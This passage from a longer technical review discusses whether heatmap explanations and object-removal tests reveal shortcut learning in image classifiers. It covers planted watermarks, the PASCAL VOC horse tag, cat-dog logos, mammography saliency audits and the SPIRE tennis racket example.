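Hinns and Martens first applied the tables to VGG-16, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They picked 100 clear pictures each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, and used an open-vocabulary segmentation model to search for twelve parts of each. They widened every outline by two pixels because heat tends to concentrate at edges.

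| Class and segment | Pictures found in | Average rank where found | Place in absolute chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua, eyes | 99 | 2.24 | 1st |
| Chihuahua, nose | 96 | 2.92 | 2nd |
| Chihuahua, teeth | 26 | 2.65 | 9th |
| Fire engine, wheel | 95 | 2.95 | 1st |
| Fire engine, siren | 21 | 2.52 | 7th |
| Zebra, ears | 71 | 3.21 | 1st |
| Zebra, stripes | 85 | 5.84 | 8th |

For Chihuahuas, the eyes, nose, ears and head are the four highest-ranked parts. Hinns and Martens consider this logical, since most of the dogs face the camera. The fire engine results show the effect of absolute aggregation on real data. In the pictures where the model found a siren, the siren has the best average rank of all twelve parts, but it ranks seventh overall because the model found it in only 21 pictures.

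The zebra result is harder to accept because stripes are the most obvious difference between a zebra and a horse. The stripes probably rank low because they cover most of the animal, and average heat favours small regions, as it did with the ear in the emotion classifier's portrait.

Hinns and Martens repeated the Chihuahua chart with six heatmap methods, and the eyes came first every time. They warn that the methods agree partly because all six charts use the same segments, and so share the same penalties for missing segments. The relative ranks differ more between methods. With SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of a picture, the dog's body ranks 3.63, close to the nose at 3.57. With plain gradients, the body ranks 5.67 and the nose 2.84.

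It is also unclear which method produced the main charts. Their caption names Deep Taylor decomposition, but the Chihuahua figures are identical to those in the appendix for LRP-Z, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The difference matters because *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that Deep Taylor decomposition produces nearly the same pattern whichever output it starts from. It passes only positive contributions back through the network, and each layer blends them further. On VGG-16, a method using the same rule gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one picture of both animals. LRP-Z does not have this problem, because in networks like VGG-16 it equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel value.

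If the charts do use Deep Taylor decomposition, a Chihuahua's eyes might rank first whichever label the heatmap is computed for. Computing the heatmaps for "fire engine" on the same dogs would test this. The eyes also rank first with LRP-Z, so the Chihuahua result probably holds, but the appendix has no similar check with a second method for the zebras and fire engines.

### Climbers, divers and anglers

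A classifier with a known bias is a better test of the tables. The Biased Action Recognition dataset has 1,941 training pictures of six actions, with each action shown in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water. Its 654 test pictures show the same actions in other settings.

Hinns and Martens trained one small network on the biased pictures. They trained a second network of the same design on a training set that also included some of the test pictures, along with randomly cropped and flipped copies. They then compared the average ranks of segments for three of the actions, where a lower number means a more influential segment.

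| Action and segment | Biased network | Less biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, person | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| Climbing, rock | 2.21 | 3.03 |
| Diving, person | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Diving, water | 2.51 | 3.49 |
| Diving, sea | 2.68 | 3.31 |
| Fishing, person | 4.32 | 3.87 |
| Fishing, sea | 3.34 | 3.76 |
| Fishing, river | 3.88 | 3.88 |

The changes are mostly as expected. People became more influential for all three actions, while rock and water became less influential, although the river's influence did not change. The drop for rock is more than twice the gain for climbers. Even in the second network, people are the most influential segment only for climbing, and the most influential segment for diving is "mountain". Hinns and Martens attribute the remaining reliance on backgrounds to the many biased pictures still in the second training set.

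The comparison is flawed because cropping and flipping could have changed the ranks even without the new pictures. A third network, trained on the biased pictures with cropping and flipping, would separate the two causes. With only one network of each kind, it is also hard to tell how much the ranks would change by chance. Training two networks on identical pictures from different random starting points would give some idea.

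### How common a watermark must be

In their most carefully controlled experiment, Hinns and Martens created the bias themselves. They took ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras and stamped a watermark, with varying text but fixed colour and size, in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They trained a separate network for each of several watermarking rates, from 0% to 100% of the zebras, and computed LRP-Z heatmaps on watermarked test pictures.

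| Training zebras with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark | Place among 12 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 | 11th |
| 10% | 9.74 | 12th |
| 15% | 4.98 | 2nd |
| 20% | 3.88 | 1st |
| 25% | 2.27 | 1st |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1st |

In the first row, where the network had never seen a watermark in training, the watermark ranked second to last. Its later rise must therefore come from what the networks learned. Without this comparison, the watermark's small size and sharp edges might have explained its high rank, as shape probably did for the ear in the portrait. Someone examining a real classifier seldom has an unbiased version to compare it with, and would see only a single row of this table.

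The sudden jump between 10% and 15% is less certain. Because there is only one network per rate, an unlucky training run could move the threshold by several points. Real watermarks can be about this common. Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures in the older PASCAL VOC dataset had one, though the mammogram experiments give reason to doubt that heatmaps reliably expose them. One advantage of named segments is that the results from all four corners go into a single row. Clustering similar heatmaps, another way to summarize them, would probably produce a separate group for each corner.

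Accuracy was a weaker sign of the problem. It stayed fairly stable with watermarks on up to 25% of the training zebras, and at 25% it differed by only 3.6 percentage points between clean and watermarked test pictures. The difference reached 50 points when every training zebra had a watermark. That network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse. The networks trained at lower rates used the watermark alongside real features such as the eyes, and those features were enough to identify most zebras without it.

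Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal a reliance that accuracy hides. They can, but accuracy is an insensitive measure of reliance because it changes only when the top label does. If a watermark raises the probability of "zebra" from 90% to 99%, accuracy stays the same, though the gap between the two underlying scores grows by 2.4. Averaging that growth over the test pictures might reveal the reliance on the watermark just as early without a heatmap, and adding the watermark to pictures of horses would reveal even more.

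### Who chooses the names

The watermark could appear in the table only because Hinns and Martens had put it on the list in place of "neck". For the ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT for twelve regions likely to be characteristic of each class, then edited the lists to remove anything too abstract or hard to detect. The final lists contain only parts of the dog, the vehicle or the zebra.

That choice determines much of the result in advance. The Chihuahua table shows only that the eyes rank above the dog's other parts. It can't include a sofa, a lead or the hand holding the dog, however strongly the heatmap highlights them, so it can't show that the network ignores them. A list of characteristic regions will consist almost entirely of plausible associations, but the examination is meant to find the implausible ones. Hinns and Martens also discarded pictures with a second prominent subject,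 such as a Chihuahua with a feather boa. This made the label clearer, but it removed some of the pictures in which other objects were most likely to matter.

One remedy is to add a row for everything outside the named segments. If that row ranked high, someone would have to check the pictures to find out why. Another is to add a standard set of possible sources of bias to every list, such as text, logos, borders, hands, grass and sky. Neither helps if the segmentation model can't find the segments it is given. It found "stripes" in 85 of the 100 zebra pictures, but a "body" in only 20 and a "neck" in 3.

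Automatic filters can narrow the list further. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) asks the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class and uses a segmentation model to find them. It keeps an attribute only if it is found in at least 15% of the class's pictures and its segments overlap sufficiently with the object. This left 3,602 attributes for ImageNet. Both rules make sense for describing what a hornbill looks like, but the first would exclude a watermark found in 10% of zebra pictures, and the second tends to exclude backgrounds.

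Elisha and colleagues describe their heatmaps as effective at excluding spurious correlations. This makes the explanations tidier, but nobody can use a method that leaves out spurious regions to discover them. They do acknowledge that biases in the language model may carry over into the explanations.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use unnamed regions instead of named segments. They divide every image into the same regions, such as a grid of squares, and rank the regions by average heat for three classifiers: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut. If the examined classifier's ranking resembles the shortcut classifier's in ways that the balanced classifier's ranking doesn't explain, the examined classifier is probably using the shortcut.

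In one test, a network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 X-rays in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in all but 50. With the balanced network's ranking controlled for, the correlation between this network's ranking and that of a network predicting sex was between 0.76 and 0.92. The correlation fell towards zero as the training set included more X-rays that broke the pattern. The method can detect cues that no person could name, but somebody must still suspect the shortcut and have labels for it. It also needs images that line up, as X-rays roughly do, because a watermark that moves from corner to corner would be spread over four regions.

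### Editing segments instead of averaging heat

Before their heatmap tables, the same two researchers had tried a more direct approach. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, edit one named segment at a time and record whether the label changes. For a segment name $l$, the count is:

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x}\mathbf{1}\big(\mathrm{name}(S_x^j)=l\ \wedge\ g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\big)$$

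Here $S_x^j$ is segment $j$ of picture $i_x$, $c_x$ is the original label, $g$ gives the label after editing, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The edit can be a blur, a change of colour, or a patch painted in by an image generator. Each count records an actual change in the classifier's output, so this tests whether the classifier relies on the segment, at least for the edit used.

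They tried it on the same action pictures, with a small network that scored 99.43% on the training set but 21.41% on the test set, where always answering "diving" would have scored 24%. The network could have failed because it relied on backgrounds or because it memorized its training pictures, and the segment counts help distinguish the two. Among the blurred segments that changed a "climbing" label, 46.2% were rock, 11.7% were trees, and fewer than 4% were people.

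This result conflicts with the heatmap table, where rock and people scored almost the same for a similarly trained network. Segment size probably explains some of the difference. Blurring a cliff changes far more of the picture than blurring a distant climber, so the counts favour large segments, whereas average heat favours small ones. Blurring a random patch the same size as each segment would provide a baseline for the counts.

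The ranking of segments also depends on what the counts are divided by. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, or 5% of the whole set. Removing the watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all pictures, which ranked it behind trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and four other segments. But when they divided by the number of pictures in which the model had found each segment, the watermark ranked first, with 24.5%.

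That lead is fragile, partly because "banner" came second with 23.8%, which could be as few as 5 pictures out of 21. The edits also differed. An image generator filled in the watermarks, while most other segments were blurred, and a blurred patch can change a classifier's prediction merely by looking unnatural. Generated patches have faults too. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, the generator sometimes changed the rowers' faces or wrote text across the grass.

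Counterfactual tables also take a lot of computation, since a thousand pictures with ten segments each require 10,000 edited copies for the classifier to label. Many of these edits add nothing to the table because they don't change the label. For one of the six actions, the segment that most often changed the label did so only twice, although every action had at least 163 training pictures. If a climbing picture contains both rock and dirt, either may be enough to keep the label when the other is blurred, and then neither is counted. Recording the change in score would recover some of this lost evidence, as would editing two segments together. Using the heatmap table to choose a few suspicious names and editing only those segments would take less computation, and would also make it practical to remove whole objects, such as tennis rackets.

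## Watermarks and mammograms: do heatmaps show what a model learned?

Hinns and Martens deliberately added watermarks to their zebra images, but datasets can also contain such marks by accident. Researchers used PASCAL VOC as a benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a photographer's tag in one corner. The discovery became a standard example of how heatmaps can reveal what a classifier has learned. Later experiments have made it much less certain that heatmaps can do this.

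### The tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the 9,963 pictures of the 2007 edition. One was a neural network the researchers had adapted from an existing one, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches. Both were highly accurate on the test pictures, which came from the same collection as the training pictures.

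The two classifiers' heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, were very different. On one horse picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the tag in the bottom left corner. To check whether the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

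They call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tag comes from the edited pictures, since the heatmap only suggested what to edit.

### Grouping heatmaps by where the heat is

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups. Software shrinks all the heatmaps for one label to the same small size and compares them in pairs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity of two heatmaps:

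$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two heatmaps, $\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between matching cells, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls as that sum grows.

The formula compares only the positions of the heat, whatever the picture shows there. Suppose each heatmap has four cells, with a heat of 1 in one cell and 0 in the rest, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A heatmap for a tag in the bottom left corner and one for a tag in the bottom right differ by 1 in two cells, so their similarity is $\exp(-2/0.5)$, or about 0.02. But a heatmap for a rider's boot in the bottom left corner of another picture has a similarity of 1 with the heatmap for the left-hand tag. The method would put the boot and the left-hand tag in one group and the right-hand tag in another.

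To find the number of groups, SpRAy arranges the similarities in a matrix $S$ and computes the eigenvalues of $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has the row totals of $S$ on its diagonal. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue near zero. For example, take two heatmaps centred on a tag and two centred on a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.01 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.02, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. A person then looks at some pictures from each group to work out what they have in common.

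The Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the heat was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The last two had heat on the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures, presumably because the tag covers different cells in the two formats.

Unlike a table of named objects, this method needs no list of names, which helped with the aeroplanes. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so software had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, but found it through the grouping. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

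Delzer and Bender had much less success with SpRAy. They trained classifiers on small datasets in which an unwanted feature was strongly correlated with the label, then tried to use SpRAy's groups to identify which pictures had the feature. In the most skewed versions, only 10 of the 500 pictures in each class broke the pattern. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the feature was the brightness of a plain background. When it was a watermark on photographs of faces, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. When the label was blond or other hair and the feature was the person's sex, they found no usable groups.

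Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many settings and knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results. The task was also harder than finding the horse tag, because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Six correct pictures out of 30 is poor labelling but ten times what a random choice would give, and it might be enough to make a careful person suspicious.

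Some of the failures may have been discoveries. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some of them, instead of by each hospital's typical colour. The bar appeared in only one of the two classes. Delzer and Bender count this as a distraction from the feature they wanted, but someone looking for unknown biases would want to know about it. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the classifier relied on the bar.

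### Cats, dogs and a logo

The usual interpretation of the horse heatmaps is that they highlighted the tag because the classifier had learned to use it. But they might have highlighted it only because of its sharp edges and strong contrast. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo across the top, so the logo was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the logo, so it was evidence for neither. The clean version had no logos. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, combining five random starting points with five ways of dividing the pictures into training and test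 sets.

The first table shows how well the networks performed. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Training pictures | Tied test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

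The networks trained on tied pictures scored 0.92, but only 0.79 once the logo no longer matched the animal, so they relied on the logo. The networks trained on balanced pictures did equally well on every test set. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the logo should be much hotter for the tied networks than for the balanced ones.

To find out, Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the logo. They ignored minus signs and divided the average heat on the logo's pixels by the average heat on all pixels:

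$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{p\in W}|a_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p}|a_p|}$$

Here $a_p$ is the heat on pixel $p$, $W$ is the set of $D_w$ pixels in the logo, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. The logo covers about 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means it receives 24% of the heat.

They used five heatmap methods: integrated gradients; deconvolution, which passes the network's output back through its layers in reverse; Gradient SHAP, which is related to integrated gradients but adds random noise; and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. As a control they used a Laplace filter, which involves no classifier. It adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so the result is zero in an even area and large at an edge. These are the average ratios for cat pictures.

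| Method | Tied training | Balanced training | Clean training | Tied training, no logo in test picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge filter (no classifier) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

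The heatmaps highlighted the logo for every network, including those that had learned nothing from it, and did so most strongly for the networks trained without any logos. The edge filter gave much the same result as most of the heatmaps. Someone who saw nearly twice the average heat on the logo in a balanced network's heatmap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network used the logo to tell cats from dogs.

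Clark and colleagues also calculated that whether the test picture had a logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these ratios, depending on the method. Whether training was tied or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

The percentages make training look less important than it is, because explained variation depends on the square of a difference. With integrated gradients, adding the logo to a cat picture raised the ratio by 0.78 for the tied networks, while tied training raised it by 0.17 compared with balanced training. The second effect is about a fifth of the first, but a fifth squared is only 4%. Training had an effect in the expected direction for all five methods. The difference is easy to detect with over a thousand test pictures and a balanced network for comparison, but nobody could tell from the tied network alone whether 1.89 was high.

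### Reversing the colours

Clark and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps highlighted the logo because it was bright. In most image files, 0 stands for black and 1 for white. They reversed this coding and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the old ones. The pictures contained the same information, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the logo's area less heat when the logo was there than when it was missing. Integrated gradients did the same for the tied and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the logo.

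The likely reason is the baseline in integrated gradients, which is zero by default. If a logo pixel has a value of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.5, its heat is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With reversed coding, its value is 0.1 and its gradient is −0.5, so its heat is −0.05, or 0.05 without the sign. The network still uses the pixel in the same way, but the zero baseline now means white instead of black, and a pale logo differs less from white. LRP-ε behaves similarly because in many networks it comes close to multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. Anyone using these methods should therefore try more than one baseline.

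Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole pictures. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs. In the tied version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were lighter. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures. Yet with four of the five methods, the heat assigned to lightness depended mostly on how light the test picture was, whichever version the network had learned from. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness more heat in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the tied networks, as a good heatmap should.

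### How far the result reaches

Grad-CAM was not among the five methods, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the main EmoCAM table. Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer and doesn't multiply by pixel brightness, so reversing the colours might affect it much less. The result is more worrying for the photo geolocation scores, because Theiner and colleagues used integrated gradients and also discarded the signs.

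Ignoring whether heatmap values were positive or negative may have hidden part of the effect Clark and colleagues were looking for, because a logo whose positive and negative values cancel out can score as high as one whose values all count towards "dog". A natural next test would be to add up the signed values over the logo for integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Clark and colleagues also used only one kind of small network and left every heatmap method on its default settings, though many users also keep the defaults.

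A balanced network might also have a good reason to process the logo. Where the logo covers a dog's ear, the network can recognize the ear better if it subtracts the logo's brightness. Clark and colleagues call a feature used this way a suppressor. Heat on a suppressor would reflect something the network does, but it wouldn't indicate a bias. But suppression can't be the main explanation here, because the networks trained without logos had no chance to learn this correction, yet they produced the most heat.

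The evidence from the horse case is stronger than these results might suggest. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both classifiers the same tagged picture, but only one heatmap highlighted the tag, so the tag's visual contrast alone can't explain the difference. The classifiers were very different kinds, however, so their heatmaps could have differed for other reasons too. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car still provide good evidence, because those tests don't depend on heatmaps.

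Comparing networks trained at different watermark rates, as in the zebra experiment, also answers much of the objection, since the watermark's edges can't explain a change in its rank. But the two experiments gave different results for networks trained without watermarks. The watermark ranked second to last for the zebra network, while the logo was hottest for Clark and colleagues' clean networks. One possible reason is that Hinns and Martens averaged the signed values first, which lets opposite values along an edge cancel. They also compared the watermark with other sharp-edged segments such as eyes, whereas Clark and colleagues compared the logo with the whole picture, including plain backgrounds.

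The zebra experiment had no balanced version in which equal shares of horses and zebras carried watermarks, so the watermark's rise could have come from the network's exposure to watermarks rather than from their link with the label. Clark and colleagues' figures make that unlikely, because with integrated gradients, exposure without a link reduced the heat from 2.44 to 1.72. The comparison is therefore informative, but someone examining a finished product usually can't retrain it and may not know which feature to vary.

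### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that examiner's situation. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

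They first measured reliance without heatmaps. They took pictures that the classifier did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. They treated a classifier as relying on the signal if this fraction was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.10 for every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map in which only the tag is hot. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.01 for two unrelated photographs. The results for the dog photographs were as follows.

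| Method | Classifier that relies on the tag | Normal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the normal classifier's heatmaps matched the ideal map slightly better than those of the classifier that relied on the tag. The methods did better on hand X-rays, where the figures for integrated gradients were 0.67 and 0.46, but a normal classifier's heatmaps still showed considerable heat on the tag. These results support Clark and colleagues' conclusion with different pictures and signals. The blurred background was hard to detect with any heatmap method, even for someone who knew about it.

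An examiner who doesn't know about the tag may not have any pictures that include it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore used untagged pictures to compare the heatmaps of classifiers that relied on the tag with those of normal classifiers, and concluded that an examiner couldn't rely on the heatmaps for a warning. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two sets of heatmaps was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods, which they classify as weak. So the heatmaps differed, but those of two normal classifiers trained from different starting points might differ as much, and nothing in the difference would point to a tag.

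They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 3 from people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 from people who saw only the predictions. Warning participants about possible signals did not change either figure. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user supplies.

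It is still an open question whether explanations can expose unknown spurious correlations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and concludes that some explanations may. Adebayo and colleagues themselves accept heatmaps as a way to check for a visible signal that someone already suspects, if the heatmaps are made from pictures that contain the signal and for the label associated with it. A table of highlighted objects extends this check to every category the detector can recognize. But the table would also include a tag that heatmaps highlighted for a normal classifier, so it needs its own controls.

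### Controls from a mammography audit

If a heatmap highlights a tumour, doctors may take that as evidence that the classifier has recognized the cancer. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) asked whether heatmaps are as good for women with dense breasts, in which white tissue can hide a tumour, as for other women. The study used 1,345 mammograms with cancer, three types of convolutional network and three heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one small window at a time and records how far the cancer score drops. Radiologists had outlined every lesion, so there were no detector errors.

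At first sight the heatmaps were clearly worse for dense breasts. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the lesion, or within 5 mm of it, in 44% of the mammograms of dense breasts and 58% of the others. To make sure that differences in size didn't cause this, Jaheen also computed a score that corrects for chance. In simplified form, it is:

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{\text{heat on lesion}/\text{area of lesion}}{\text{heat elsewhere}/\text{area elsewhere}}$$

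A uniform heatmap scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion. Each additional bit means the ratio is twice as large. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 8% of the heat, the ratio is (8/2) / (92/98), or about 4.3, which is 2.1 bits. The table shows the average score for dense breasts minus the average for the others.

| Difference in bits | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
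| Before adjustment | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| After adjusting for the kinds of case | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |
| Contrast map, no classifier | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Much of the initial difference arose because the two groups had different cancers. Clusters of tiny calcium specks were more common in dense breasts (59% against 32%) and scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. That alone would produce a difference of about half a bit. The adjustment also covers lesion size, breast size and other factors. The remaining difference for occlusion came mainly from one of the three networks and was no longer statistically significant when Jaheen let the adjustment vary between heatmap methods.

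The contrast map serves the same purpose as Clark and colleagues' edge filter. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Its score was also lower for dense breasts, so part of the problem is that lesions are less conspicuous in them. The unadjusted differences for all three methods were larger than the contrast map's, but after correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's was clearly larger.

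Jaheen also replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. If heatmaps depended only on the image, those of dense breasts should still have differed from the others. The difference disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for integrated gradients on the one network where that method was tested. The difference therefore depends on what the networks learned, which is some reassurance about Grad-CAM, a method the cat and dog experiment did not include. The test does not show that the networks rely on the hot regions.

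To measure reliance, Jaheen filled in each lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the cancer score fell. Filling in any part of a mammogram might change the score, so Jaheen subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts. The difference equalled a factor of about 1.4 in the odds of cancer, and it shrank but remained after adjustment.

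The weaker heatmaps for dense breasts may therefore be partly accurate. If a network makes less use of a lesion, a good heatmap should put less heat on it. A doctor who sees the heat elsewhere would be right to distrust the prediction. Replacing the heatmap with one that reliably highlights the lesion would hide the fact that the network makes less use of it.

In 94% to 99% of the mammograms, removing the hottest pixels also lowered the cancer score more than removing the coldest, so the heatmaps tended to mark pixels that affected the score. This is compatible with the results for cats and dogs, because conspicuous spots in a mammogram are often what a classifier should use, whereas the logo was conspicuous but useless. The audit used one collection of old film mammograms, each showing a lesion that a radiologist had found, so it can't show how the heatmaps behave when a cancer is invisible.

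The same controls would work for a table of detected objects. We could rebuild the EmoCAM table with an edge filter in place of Grad-CAM, keeping EmoNet's labels and the detector's boxes. Foliage is full of fine edges, so if plants were just as strongly associated with surprise in the new table, we could explain the association without assuming that EmoNet had learned anything about plants. Random weights would provide another comparison. Filling in the plants would directly test whether EmoNet relies on them. This test works even when a heatmap misses an object that matters, as happens with a tennis racket classifier that relies on the person.

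## Tennis rackets and people: removing objects to test reliance

A classifier can depend on an object that its heatmap doesn't highlight. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, therefore looked for spurious associations by removing objects. Their method, SPIRE, covers one kind of object in many photographs and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. It then retrains the classifier to weaken the associations it finds. They worked mainly with COCO, whose annotators outlined the objects by hand, so detector errors don't affect the results. The classifier was ResNet18, a small convolutional network that predicts which of COCO's 80 categories a photograph contains.

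### Four groups of photographs

For a pair of objects such as a tennis racket and a person, SPIRE sorts the photographs into four groups: those with both objects, only the racket, only the person, and neither. The racket is the main object, which the classifier is supposed to detect. In the photographs with both, Plumb and colleagues cover the people with grey boxes, leave the racket visible, and run the classifier again. Its prediction about the racket changed in 63% of these photographs.

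Results on unedited photographs also suggest that the classifier relies on people to detect rackets. Among photographs with a racket, it detected the racket in 86.6% of those that also showed a person, but in only 41.2% of those that did not. Every photograph in which it reported a racket that wasn't there contained a person.

An ordinary accuracy figure would hide all this. The table combines the error rate in each group with the group's approximate frequency in COCO.

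| Group | Photographs per 10,000 | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 297 | 13.4% | 40 |
| Racket only | 3 | 58.8% | 2 |
| Person only | 5,103 | 0.5% | 26 |
| Neither | 4,597 | 0% | 0 |

The classifier is right 99.3% of the time. It misses most rackets that appear without people, but COCO has so few of these images that they account for only 2 of the 68 errors. In a sports shop's catalogue, where most rackets are shown without a player, the same classifier could well miss more than half of the rackets. The error rate for people without rackets is very low, but that group is so large that it accounts for nearly 40% of the errors.

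### A heatmap that seemed to clear the classifier

Plumb and colleagues show one photograph in which a plain gradient heatmap would lead a reader to think the classifier ignores the person. But the classifier no longer found the racket when they removed the person, and it still reported a racket when they removed only the racket.

This is the opposite of the watermark error, where heatmaps highlighted a logo that the classifier did not use. Plain gradients can miss an object that has already raised the score as high as it will go, which may have happened with the person here. Integrated gradients were made to fix this flaw.

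One photograph and one heatmap method can't show how often this happens. But the example would be hard to catch in a table of highlighted objects, because it would count toward the entry for rackets under the label "tennis racket", an association readers would expect to see.

### Objects that occur together and objects the classifier uses

To search for other associations, Plumb and colleagues took every pair of object categories that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs, about 2,700 pairs. For each pair, they removed the second object and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. In 29 pairs, it changed at least 40% of the time. Hinns and Martens later counted changed labels in a similar way in their segment-editing tables.

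Results for pairs with few photographs are less certain. With 25 photographs, ten changed answers are enough to reach 40%, and a pair with a true rate of 20% would reach that by chance nearly 2% of the time. A few of the weaker entries may therefore be included only by chance.

The next table shows why counting which objects occur together, though it takes less work, would not find the same pairs. Lift here counts all objects present, whether or not a heatmap highlights them, and compares photographs of the main object with all photographs.

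| Main object | Other object | Other object in all photographs | Other object in photographs with the main one | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% | 7.56 |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% | 6.44 |
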